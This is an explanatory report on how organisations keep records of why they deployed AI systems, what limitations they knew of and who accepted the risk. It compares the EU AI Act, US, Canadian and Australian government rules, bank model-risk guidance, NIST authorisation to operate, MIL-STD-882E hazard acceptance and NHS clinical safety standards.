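# Keeping the record of AI deployment decisions through reorganisations, staff turnover and supplier changes

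## What has to be remembered about a decision to deploy

A deployment decision is the choice to put an AI or other automated system into real use, to widen its use, or to keep it running after a review. Organisations often have to account for such a choice years later, when the staff who made it have left, the department has merged with another, or the software supplier has changed. They usually need to explain why they deployed the system, what limitations they knew about at the time, and who accepted the risk.

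A known limitation is a fault, a gap in testing or a condition under which the system is unsafe to use that someone in the organisation or at its supplier knew of when the decision was made. Accepting the risk means that a named person with the authority to do so states that the residual risk (what remains after the planned safeguards) is tolerable. Someone who only attends the meeting where a project is approved has not accepted the risk.

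People ask the three questions for different purposes. A successor who inherits the system needs to know which faults to watch for. An auditor checks whether the person who approved it was entitled to. A court needs dates, because liability can depend on whether somebody knew of a fault before it did harm. A public inquiry tends to focus on the reasons, as three inquiries into Robodebt did. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically, using simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. A person whom the system injured may only want to know whether anybody foresaw the harm. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) describes these differences with a model from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor owes an account to a forum, and what counts as an adequate account depends on the forum. But an organisation has to write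 things down before it knows which forum it will face.

A decision to deploy is usually made in stages. Suppose a district manager in a city housing department agrees to a three-month pilot of a tool that ranks repair requests by urgency, on condition that staff also read every request. The staff notice that the tool ranks requests in poor English too low, and they correct the rankings by hand. The head of housing then signs a memo approving citywide use, citing the pilot's good results. There are too many requests across the city for staff to read them all, so they stop doing the check. The next spring, an IT officer connects the tool to the queue for damp and mould complaints on the basis of a two-line change ticket. Two years later, the procurement team renews the contract because a new tender would cost more.

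The file on all this contains one approval memo. The memo is sound evidence that the head of housing signed, but anyone who relied on it alone would be misled, because the pilot's results depended on a check that staff no longer make and the memo predates the use on mould complaints. The pilot, approval, expansion and renewal were separate deployment decisions with different decision-makers. Nobody saw the lapse of the check as a decision, though it probably added more risk than any of the four. The department needed a decision record at each point where the reasons or the limitations changed. A decision record is a dated document that states a decision, its reasons, the options rejected, the known limitations and the person who decided.

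### What makes information a record

The department will have plenty of information about its tool, such as chat messages, slides and a spreadsheet of pilot results, but much of it would not convince an auditor. ISO's *Information and documentation — Records management* (2016), the international standard ISO 15489-1, defines records as information that an organisation or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, either to meet legal obligations or in the course of business. Its note on "evidence" is stricter than everyday usage, since it must be possible to show that the material arose in the normal course of business and is complete and unaltered. A memo that a manager writes for an inquiry five years later may be honest and useful, but by that test it is testimony rather than a record of the decision.

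The standard names four properties that an organisation has to protect in its records. The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record* defines them briefly, and each can fail while the other three hold:

- Authenticity: the record is what it purports to be, from the person and the time it purports to come from. It fails if someone types the "March" approval memo in November, after the first complaint.
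- Reliability: the contents are a full and accurate account of the facts. It fails if the minutes read "no concerns raised" when an engineer spent ten minutes describing a fault.
- Integrity: the record is complete and unaltered, and any authorised addition is traceable. It fails if somebody deletes the page on wrong rankings from the risk assessment and leaves no trace of the edit.
- Usability: people can locate, retrieve and present the record in reasonable time. It fails if the signed risk acceptance sits in a former officer's mailbox under the subject line "Re: Tuesday".

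The first and third of these are harder to prove for electronic files than they were for paper. Archivists and courts presume a record is authentic if its creator relied on it in ordinary business. InterPARES, a research project on preserving electronic records, holds that this presumption needs support when records are kept in electronic systems, where people can alter them by accident or on purpose. The keeper has to establish the record's identity and show that it is intact.

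Much of that proof is outside the document's text. The Digital Preservation Coalition separates a record's content, such as the minutes of a meeting, from its context (who made it, in which business process, and how it relates to other records) and its structure (the format and the software). Context is usually stored in metadata, which is often difficult to extract when an organisation moves out of an old filing system. A deployment record may well have to last longer than the system that first stored it.

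### Records from a system and records about it

Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records *from* an algorithmic system from records *about* it. Records from the system show how people used it, what they did through its interface and what results it produced. A log is a record of this kind that software makes automatically. Records about the system cover how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, and include risk assessments, model specifications, validation criteria and staff training manuals.

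If the housing department's logs were perfect, an auditor could see the text, score and software version for every request since the pilot, and which officer opened it. The auditor could work out that requests in poor English waited eleven days longer than others, and that the gap was there from the first day. But the logs would not show why the department wanted the tool, or whether the head of housing had heard about the language problem before signing. People argued over the purchase in meetings and emails, mostly before the software processed any requests, so more detailed logging would not record those arguments.

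Chappidi and colleagues put the same point in practical terms when they distinguish passive from active record-keeping. Passive measures capture events automatically, while active measures rely on a person to enter what no mechanism captures, including reasons. Their example is the short note that programmers attach to a change in code. The software can store the change unaided, but only the programmer can supply the reason for it.

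Logs do help answer the three questions, as a check on the other records. If a manager testifies that nobody could have spotted the fault at launch, the logs from launch week may contradict that. The other records also tend to describe what should happen rather than what does. The staff manual may require an officer to read every request while the logs show that officers opened one in forty. A department that kept only the manual would unknowingly give a false account of its safeguards.

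### Where the memory sits

If nobody wrote the reasons down, they can still survive for a time in people's memories. *Engaging Corporate Heritage* (Active History, 2012) quotes the Society of American Archivists' definition of institutional memory, which includes both records and personal knowledge, "especially the stories that explain the reasons behind certain decisions or procedures".

The usual map of those places comes from a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, which more than 300 articles had cited when Anderson and Sun (2010), in *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, traced its influence. Organisational memory, on Walsh and Ungson's definition, is stored information from an organisation's history that people can bring to bear on present decisions. Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How do organizations remember?*, describe the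 five stores inside the organisation:

- Individuals, with their own recollections. The district manager remembers the language problem.
- Culture, the way members think and feel about problems. Repair staff share a sense that the tool is "really for plumbing".
- Transformations, the logic by which the organisation turns inputs into outputs; "routines" is close enough. Officers still reread any request under thirty words, a habit left over from the pilot.
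- Structure, which here means chiefly roles and reporting lines. A repairs technology board exists and has to approve changes.
- Ecology, the physical workplace. The pilot team sat beside the interpreters.

Outside archives are a sixth store. Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories*, a software vendor's guide, lists former employees, government bodies and competitors as examples. For an AI system, the supplier would be another, with its test reports and fault lists.

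The map is theoretical and has had little testing. Fiedler and Welpe observe that Walsh and Ungson cite no quantitative study of organisational memory, and that other scholars have treated the idea as a metaphor. Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, point out that the list omits an organisation's own databases and paper files, which they assume was an oversight. Anyone asking about records has to add these files as a seventh store. Fiedler and Welpe provide some evidence for including them, from a survey of 122 respondents in multi-unit firms in German-speaking Europe. Standardised procedures were associated with better organisational memory, and the association was entirely explained by codification, meaning that people wrote knowledge down where colleagues could use it. The survey cannot establish that writing knowledge down caused the better memory.

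Staff turnover, reorganisation and supplier change damage these stores unevenly. (A supplier change is any change in who provides a system or in what they provide, whether through a new contract, a takeover, a bankruptcy or a retired model.) Reasoning from the definitions, one would expect losses like these:

| Store | Staff turnover | Reorganisation | Supplier change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Leavers take reasons and doubts with them | People stay but scatter, and colleagues no longer know whom to ask | The supplier's engineers, who knew the faults, drop out of reach |
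| Culture | Fades as newcomers outnumber old hands | Breaks when merged teams adopt one side's habits | Mostly survives, and may not fit the new system |
| Routines | The steps survive, the reasons for them go | New procedures replace old ones | Workarounds outlive the old faults; new faults have none |
| Structure | Posts survive with new holders | The post or board that accepted the risk disappears | Duties shift between customer and supplier |
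| Workplace | Little direct loss | Office moves split teams and papers | Little direct loss |
| Outside archives | Grow, since each leaver becomes an outside source | Survive, but contacts lapse | Access to the old supplier's tests and fault lists may end |
| Own files | Survive without the person who knew where they were | Split, move or lose their owner | Survive, except for whatever sat on the supplier's platform |

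Very roughly, when staff leave, an organisation may lose track of why it deployed a system; when it reorganises, of who accepted the risk; and when it changes supplier, of which limitations were known at the time of deployment.

Losing the person who knows where things are deserves more attention than it gets, because every file may remain in place and still be of little use to the next person. Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months studying a company's telephone helpline for personnel questions. In the opening turns of one call about a missing eye-care benefit, the agent used a call-tracking system, a staff phone list, a benefits database on a separate terminal, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper. Ackerman and Halverson call these "many small memories", and most of the agent's mental work lay in knowing which one to consult.

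The best-known source on reorganisation is Pollitt's essay on public bodies, *Institutional Amnesia* (2000). Pollitt argues that new organisations quickly lose touch with their predecessors' records and staff, and that new chiefs feel pressure to do something new rather than find out what came before. One hospital chief executive proudly told Pollitt that she had removed all but one of the existing directors of service within 18 months. Pollitt also asks who keeps the authoritative records when public and private bodies run something together, a question that applies well to AI procurement. If the contract leaves this open, the customer may hold the approval while the supplier holds the list of faults, and neither file is enough on its own.

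Corbett, Grube and colleagues (2017), in *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?*, would object to relying so heavily on files. Drawing on 40 interviews about four policies in three countries, they argue that no single body can hold the full memory of a process it shared with others, and that memory is held by people who keep retelling and reinterpreting it. They want documents combined with that living memory. This is a persuasive account of how officials learn from past policy, and it explains why a successor learns more from an hour with the district manager than from the memo. It helps a court much less, because a story that changes with each telling is poor evidence of who accepted a risk on a given date, and the people telling it may benefit from a particular version.

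The harm done by forgetting is less settled than the literature's tone suggests. Pollitt relied largely on anecdote and conceded that nobody could estimate the extent of the problem. Stark, Gajural and colleagues, in *Institutional Amnesia and Public Administration*, judged that theory and data had given little support to the common claim that lost memory leads organisations to repeat past mistakes, and set out to supply the missing support with a survey of 1,608 people and 75 interviews. Stark (2024) sees benefits in some forgetting. The case for keeping deployment records does not depend on the claim about repetition, because an injured person is owed an answer whether or not the organisation would make the same mistake twice.

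### Four failures behind "we have no record of that"

An organisation that cannot answer one of the three questions will often reply that it has no record. Pollitt lists four situations this can cover: the organisation never documented the decision; it did, but lost the records; the records exist but staff cannot get at them quickly; or the records are within reach but nobody thinks of using them. The fourth matters for a successor who never looks. Courts, auditors and inquiries do look, and their problem is that they find the document but cannot tell what it means. The four failures below replace Pollitt's fourth situation with this one.

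Sometimes the record is never written. When the housing department's check on the rankings lapsed, no one recorded it. Pollitt cites a study of OFTEL, then Britain's telecommunications regulator, which worked largely through meetings and kept poor records of them. At times its consultants were the best substitute for a memory. Nothing done later fully makes up for a missing record. Interviews can recover some of the reasons while the people involved are alive and willing to talk, but they provide recollections rather than a record made at the time.

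Sometimes a record is written but not kept. The pilot team recorded the language problem in a shared workspace, and the department closed the workspace when the pilot ended. Records can be lost without anyone intending it. Pollitt mentions databases that automatically delete old entries as new ones arrive, and OFTEL's haphazard filing of email, which caused parts of the record to disappear. An inquirer should treat this failure differently from the first, because a missing document is not evidence that the decider had no reasons.

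A record can be *kept but not findable*, as when a signed risk acceptance is still in the mailbox of an officer who has left. A senior European Commission official told Pollitt that there were plenty of archives of past analyses, but that staff had no time to consult them and, with people moving so often, some did not know they existed. This is the most reversible of the four failures, but finding the record takes longer after each move of office or software.

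A record can be found and still not be understood. The auditor opens a spreadsheet headed "Pilot results v3 FINAL", with a column labelled "adj." in which most values are 1. The column marks the requests that staff re-ranked by hand, so the spreadsheet is the best evidence anywhere that the department knew of the language problem. The auditor cannot tell this without the district manager or a line of explanation. Pollitt warned that electronic records more often lack information about why and in what circumstances they were made, which readers need in order to judge how far to trust a document. The author can add an explanation in a few minutes while still in the job, but adding one later may be impossible.

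## What laws and standards require to be recorded and kept

Few people will add that line of explanation unprompted, so it matters what the law and the main standards require them to write down. An inquirer can learn from a legal text which organisation should hold a document, from what date, and whether its absence is a breach, but not whether anybody wrote it. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for the tools that turn high-level principles into workable structures and procedures. An agency that lacks such tools can have a clear duty to keep a record and still not have one.

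The EU's AI Act has the longest list of required records. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The United States, Canada and Australia have rules for their own government agencies. The American rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Canada has a Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and Australia has a Policy for the responsible use of AI in government, now in version 2.0. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard for managing AI within an organisation.

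Developers of the most capable models are subject to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, if they sign it, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. American banks worked under *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it.

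| Instrument | Why the system was deployed | Known limitations | Who accepted the risk | Who keeps the record, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Reasons for the design only | Yes, in detail | Names nobody | Provider, 10 years |
| EU AI Act, logs | No | Only as they show up in use | No | Provider and deployer, at least 6 months for the logs each controls |
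| EU AI Act, rights assessment | Intended use, without reasons | Risks to the people affected | No | Deployer; no period |
| M-25-21 (US) | Purpose and expected benefit | Yes | A signature | Agency; general federal records rules |
| Canada's Directive | Yes, with alternatives | Yes | A senior approver for the riskier systems | Department; general records rules |
| Australia's policy | Yes, with alternatives | Yes | A named owner for each use | Agency; general records rules |
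| ISO/IEC 42001 | Purpose | Yes | Designated management | The organisation, for a period it sets |
| SB 53 (California) | Intended uses | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Names nobody | Developer; 5 years for passages it redacts |
| EU code of practice | Reasons for going ahead | Yes | How the developer decided | Developer, 10 years |
| SR 11-7 (US banks, 2011–2026) | Yes | Yes | An owner for each model | Bank; no period |
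| SR 26-2 (US banks, since 2026) | Purpose | Yes, in general terms | People responsible for key activities | Bank; no period and no obligation |

The table mostly bears out the expectation that rules of this kind are strongest on limitations and weaker on reasons, rejected options and changes of owner. The main exception is reasons, which Canada, Australia and the EU code call for quite directly. The expectation holds best for changes of owner, which these texts hardly cover.

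### The European duties have not started

The AI Act's record-keeping duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. These systems are either AI in products already covered by EU safety law or AI for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule.

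Systems already in use get more time, and some may never come under the rules. The duties apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, where providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. For other systems, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the starting date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as the design stays the same. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2029 for which nobody had to write the Act's technical file. People will be asking about systems from 2025 and 2026 in the early 2030s, and the duties will not cover many of those systems.

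### Known limitations

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must write technical documentation describing the system's design, data, testing and limits. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to keep this documentation up to date and lets smaller firms use a simplified form. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, including the system's performance limits, its accuracy for the particular groups it is meant for, foreseeable harmful outcomes, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

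The customer receives a shorter version as instructions for use. Article 13 of the amended AI Act requires these instructions to cover any known circumstance that could lower the system's accuracy or endanger health, safety or rights (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Suppose the housing department's repairs tool came under these rules. If the provider had tested it on requests in poor English, the weakness would be in the technical file and probably in the instructions. But the department's own staff found the weakness during the pilot, and the Act requires much less when a deployer makes the discovery. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk, as the Act defines it, to suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. It does not require staff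 to write down a fault that falls short of that threshold. The European Commission's *Article 27* also requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the system, and to update the assessment if the body itself considers that something in it has changed.

The 2026 amendments added one duty that bears directly on the loss of knowledge about a system. When a second company takes over the provider's legal role, for example by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the first provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes", hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, and give access for testing. A provider that fails to do this risks a fine. The duty does not apply if the first provider has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and a cautious legal department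 may well include that statement routinely. The duty also applies only between providers, so it does not help a council that replaces one supplier with another.

A provider may not know its own system's limitations if the system is built on another company's model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank on a recruitment system that uses an outside company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions the provider would have to answer. They found that the provider would struggle to get the technical information it needed from the model's developer, before and after launch, although the Act requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information will pass between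 them. Punzi and colleagues worked from an abstract design, so they could identify where information would be missing but not how often this happens in practice.

### Reasons and rejected options

Annex IV requires the provider to explain its main design choices, the assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. These explanations cover why the system was built in a certain way, so a court could not learn from them why a hospital or a council started using it.

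Article 27 comes closer, requiring the deployer to describe the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, the risks to those people, the human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise. The housing department could fill in every heading without mentioning what problem it wanted to solve or what alternatives it had considered. Since the 2026 amendments, a deployer can cover some of the headings by cross-reference to its data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. That assessment has to address whether the processing is necessary, so it may be the best European source for a deployer's reasons.

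The governments' rules for their own agencies are better on this point. M-25-21 applies its main safeguards to "high-impact" AI, a category that DLA Piper (2025) describes as depending on how an agency uses the outputs rather than on the technology. Before deploying such a system, the agency must complete an impact assessment that states its purpose and expected benefit. Canada's impact assessment also includes a question on whether officials considered a process without automation and, if so, why they preferred automation. Departments must publish the results. Australia's assessment template has a heading for non-AI alternatives. An official can answer such a question in one cursory sentence, and many probably do, but even that is much easier for an inquirer to test than a bare statement of purpose.

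M-25-21 leaves a gap because agencies can exempt small, time-limited pilots from the minimum safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. In the housing example, the exemption could have covered the stage when staff found the language problem. An American agency in the same position would have to write its assessment before the wider launch, but the assessment would include the staff's manual check only if somebody passed on that knowledge.

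Of the rules for developers of frontier models, the EU code of practice has the strictest requirements for giving reasons. Its safety chapter requires signatories to justify why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how they decided to proceed. The second requirement is unusual and useful because a successor can use those conditions to judge when to reopen the decision. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report on its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, similarly requires published frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state requires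 developers to publish an account of how they weighed a launch against a delay.

### Who accepted the risk

Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the residual risk of a high-risk system "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who must judge it. The judgement is presumably the provider's, since the provider must have the risk management system, but no individual has to put their name to it. This is odd, because the Act requires names elsewhere. Annex IV requires test reports to be signed, and Article 12 requires the logs for remote biometric identification to identify the people who checked each match. An inquirer ten years later could therefore find out who verified a particular face but not who decided that the system was safe enough to sell.

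The rules for deployers are no better. Article 26 requires them to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but these people oversee the system in operation and may have had no part in the decision to use it.

Other texts do specify who must approve a system or accept its risks. Under M-25-21, the person who accepts the risk must sign the impact assessment. To waive one of the minimum safeguards for a particular system, an agency's chief AI officer must explain why in a written determination, track the waiver centrally and report it to OMB. Such a waiver comes close to a full decision record, because it has an author, a date, a stated reason and a description of the safeguard given up. ISO/IEC 42001 requires designated managers to approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risks. In Canada, a department's deputy head must approve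 systems at the third of four impact levels, and the Treasury Board must approve those at the fourth. Information security and safety engineering have stricter practices for this, the authorisation to operate and the hazard log respectively.

The rules are weakest on changes of owner. Australia's policy requires an accountable owner for each AI use within its scope and an internal register (a list of the systems in use, with an owner and basic facts for each). M-25-21 requires an inventory that agencies update every year. But a register describes the present, so when an owner leaves, a clerk replaces the old name with the successor's. Unless the software keeps earlier versions, the answer to the third question is then lost. A rule that the register must be accurate makes this more likely, because the old name is now an error. The rules would need to require the previous owner's name, the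 date of the handover and what the new owner learned about the risk. Adding a line to the register for each would take little work.

### How long, and in whose hands

The AI Act requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, quality management papers and certificates available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 18*). If a system goes on sale in 2028 and a customer is still using it in 2040, nobody will have had a duty to keep the file for the last two years, when faults in ageing software tend to matter. Article 18 gives only authorities access to the file, so a deployer or a person injured by the system needs another legal route to it.

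Each member state must set the conditions under which the documentation stays available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes before the ten years are up. The Act leaves the method to them, so one country could require a deposit with a public body and another could rely on the liquidator, who has creditors to satisfy and little reason to pay for storage. Until the member states have written their rules, the provision does not ensure that the documentation stays available.

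The required retention period for logs is much shorter. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the same minimum for providers. Other laws, especially on personal data, can change the period. Protecting the people whose data are in the logs is a serious reason for short retention, but it means that logs from launch week may be gone before the first complaint reaches a court. The Commission's AI Office, which directly supervises certain systems such as those embedded in very large online platforms, has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine under the Act. It can order a company to retain data and documents, but the company may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

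Article 27 sets no retention period for the rights assessment, but the deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, which may still have a copy. Both the technical documentation and the rights assessment must be kept up to date, and the easiest way to do that is to overwrite the old version. Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes to the system, which preserves part of the history, but it does not clearly require the provider to keep each earlier version of the file. For example, a court trying to establish what somebody knew in March 2029 would need the file as it stood then.

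Signatories to the EU code of practice keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after a model's release. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts its published documents, for instance to protect trade secrets or security, to keep the unredacted information for five years. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to keep the results of its impact assessments for a period it sets itself. The American, Canadian and Australian policies set no AI-specific period and rely on general public-records law, so the retention period depends on how an archivist classifies the file.

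### The bank guidance before and after April 2026

SR 11-7 covered all kinds of quantitative models, from credit scores to estimates of market losses, and most of them involved nothing that people in 2011 would have called AI. Its passage on documentation is still the best short statement of what a record for strangers should achieve. It called for enough detail that "parties unfamiliar with a model can understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. A spreadsheet with an unexplained column headed "adj." fails this test, even if its figures are accurate, because a new reader can't tell what the column means.

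The Federal Reserve and OCC observed in their guidance that documentation takes time and that the people who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, so banks should give them incentives to do so. The business managers who chose a model were to document the information that led to its selection, which covers the first of the three questions. Developers were to compare their approach with alternatives. Each model was to have an owner ultimately accountable for its use. The bank's inventory was to include recently retired models, restrictions on use, exceptions to policy and the names of the people responsible for development and validation. Banks were also to keep as much knowledge as possible in-house in case a vendor disappeared.

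The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, has two sentences on documentation. They say that adequate documentation supports the management of model risk and can help with continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and repairing models. The passage no longer mentions readers unfamiliar with a model, incentives for documentation, or managers' duty to record why they selected a model. The inventory now covers models under development or in use and no longer mentions retired ones, which a court is likely to ask about. It needs "sufficient information to understand model risks" rather than a set list of contents.

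Some of the old content remains elsewhere in the new text. Validators still document a model's design, including its key assumptions and judgements. Good practice still includes identifying the individuals responsible for key activities, and a bank that adapts a vendor's model should still record and justify the changes. The two texts are fairly similar on limitations. The new text mostly cuts material about recording reasons and naming people, areas where most other instruments were already weaker.

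SR 26-2 also carries less force than SR 11-7. SR 11-7 was guidance rather than law, but it referred throughout to what banks "should" do and what supervisors expected. SR 26-2 states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves the regulators' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner could still object to missing documentation, but would first have to connect it to an unsafe practice.

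The new text is also narrower in scope. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. The text's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so a bank that ran something like Robodebt could reasonably conclude that it had no model to document. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are new and changing fast. Banks are to use their existing risk management and governance practices to decide on suitable controls for these tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use them.

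There are reasons for the change. The regulators say that a single set of practices does not suit every bank, and a long file that nobody reads does not help a successor. A weaker duty also does not prove that practice has got worse. A large bank that spent fifteen years building inventories and validation reports still has the staff, software and habits to produce them, even though regulators have withdrawn their letter, and its lawyers may want the files anyway. The risk of poor records is greater for systems that banks began to use after April 2026, especially generative ones. Staff may not yet have the habit of documenting these, and a busy manager can now correctly point out that the guidance does not call for a record of why the bank chose the system.

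## Signing for a risk, and handing that responsibility on

The rules for accepting risk in computer security, weapons engineering and hospital software go further than most AI laws. They specify who must judge a system's residual risk before anyone uses it, and what evidence that person should see first. They differ widely on what happens when that person leaves the role.

### Authorisation to operate

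American federal agencies follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the US government's standards institute. The document is Revision 2 of SP 800-37, the current version. It leads up to an authorisation to operate, a senior official's decision that a system's security and privacy risks are acceptable. The steps are:

1. The system owner compiles an authorisation package. It contains an executive summary, the security and privacy plans (which safeguards the system should have), the assessment reports (which of them an assessor found working) and a plan for correcting the weaknesses.
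2. The authorising official, a senior leader accountable for the system, reviews the package and judges whether the risk to the agency, to individuals, to other organisations and to the country is acceptable.
3. If it is, the official issues a decision document with conditions, an end date and any events that should prompt a review.
4. The system owner accepts the conditions and keeps both the decision and the package.
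5. The official checks from then on that the owner is keeping to the conditions, and can withdraw the authorisation if not.

Someone looking into the decision would find the known limitations in the assessment reports and the correction plan. Agencies usually have more weaknesses than they have the resources to fix, so NIST wants the plan to take account of the reasons for accepting some of them.

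These conditions would have helped the housing department described in the first section. If its approval had required staff to read every request, ending that check would have been a breach that the official could act on. NIST also lists staff turnover and job cuts among the changes agencies should monitor, because they alter the setting the system runs in.

NIST lists a change of authorising official among the events that can trigger a review, along with new vulnerabilities and changes in the supply chain. The new official reviews the current decision and the evidence behind it. If the risk still seems acceptable, the official signs a new or updated decision document, "formally transferring responsibility and accountability". If it does not, the official can start a new authorisation or set new conditions, but cannot use those conditions to extend the original end date. An agency that keeps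 the old and new decision documents, instead of overwriting a register, can show who accepted the risk in any given year.

The rule has some weak points. The new official may read a report from an automated monitoring tool instead of the package, and would learn little from a screen of green indicators about why a predecessor was worried. Agencies with good monitoring can also drop the end date and have the official reconfirm the acceptance at intervals, as formally or informally as the agency likes. The framework covers security and privacy, so a tool that ranks requests written in poor English too low could pass every check. The package also has no section on why the agency wanted the system.

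NIST has a separate procedure for an agency that wants to use a system another agency has already authorised. An official at the second agency reviews the first agency's package and signs a statement accepting the risk of using the system for the new purpose. The second agency can also ask what the first learned from using the system that isn't in the package. In the housing example, asking this would have revealed the language problem.

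### One hazard and the people who sign for it

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, ties the seniority of the person who signs for a risk to the size of that risk. Engineers give each hazard a severity, from catastrophic (it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million) down to negligible. They also give it a probability, from frequent down to improbable, with a separate level for hazards they have eliminated. A matrix combines severity and probability into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

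The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) specifies who accepts each level of risk. High risks go to the acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a military service. Serious risks go to a program executive officer, and medium and low risks go to the program manager. They must accept the risk before people, equipment or the environment can be exposed to the hazard. For high and serious risks, a representative of the future users, equal in rank to the person accepting the risk, must formally agree.

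Suppose the army is buying a driverless supply truck, and the hazard is that its software fails to recognise a person lying in the road. The severity is catastrophic throughout, because the truck could kill that person.

| Stage | Probability | Risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trials near soldiers | Occasional | High | Acquisition executive, with the users' agreement |
| After engineers lower the top speed and fit a bumper that cuts the power | Remote | Serious | Program executive officer, with the users' agreement |
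| After they add a second, independent sensor | Improbable | Medium | Program manager |
| Two years into service, after near misses in dust | Remote | Serious | Program executive officer, with the users' agreement |

A hazard that can kill is rated at least medium risk unless engineers eliminate it, and training and warning signs don't count as elimination. The last row of the table is the most useful for a later inquiry. When a risk turns out to be higher than people thought, somebody must accept the revised risk, and the program must record that decision too.

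The matrix also gives a program manager who is behind schedule a reason to rate the hazard improbable instead of remote. That change moves the signature from the program executive officer to the program manager, who is also responsible for cost and schedule. In the standard, "improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million, which is hard to demonstrate for a new truck.

Software risk is harder still to estimate, because past failure rates are not a sound basis for predicting how often a software function will fail. MIL-STD-882E therefore grades software by how much control it has and how bad the result could be. The truck's software falls into the top grade, which calls for analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. If the team leaves any of this undone, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as high, and the program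 manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare the risk for a senior person to accept at that level. If the truck learned to recognise people from examples, reading its code would explain little of what it does, and it is hard to see how a team could honestly call the analysis complete.

The program records all this in a hazard tracking system, the military version of a hazard log (a running list of the ways a system could cause harm, with the safeguard and risk acceptance for each). The log lists the safeguards engineers identified and the ones they selected, so a reader can work out which options they rejected. The government has access to the contractor's entries and the right to use them. It also receives the documents behind each acceptance and keeps them for the life of the system, whereas the EU's AI Act requires documents to be kept for only ten years.

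MIL-STD-882E, however, has no counterpart to NIST's rule on successors. Its steps for accepting and managing risk call for a new signature when the risk changes, but not when a new official takes over. A program manager who arrives in the truck's second year inherits the medium risk without signing for it, and may not study it until after the near misses.

### Clinical safety in the English health service

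England's National Health Service (NHS) divides the work between supplier and customer. The standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a digital tool, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Both are compulsory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and they cover ordinary software as well as AI.

The manufacturer and the hospital each keep a hazard log. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, assesses the risks. The results go into a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital has to write its own, because the danger depends partly on local conditions. For a tool that looks for fractures in X-rays, the manufacturer might record in its log that the tool often misses fractures in small children. The hospital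 might record in its own log that no radiologist is on duty at night to catch the missed fractures. An investigator would need both logs to find out what people understood about the risk.

The hospital's assessment also has to cover updates and the tool's eventual removal. This long view is useful because errors can affect patients over many years. One in QRISK2, a risk calculator, led clinicians to review seven years' worth of patients whom it had scored wrongly.

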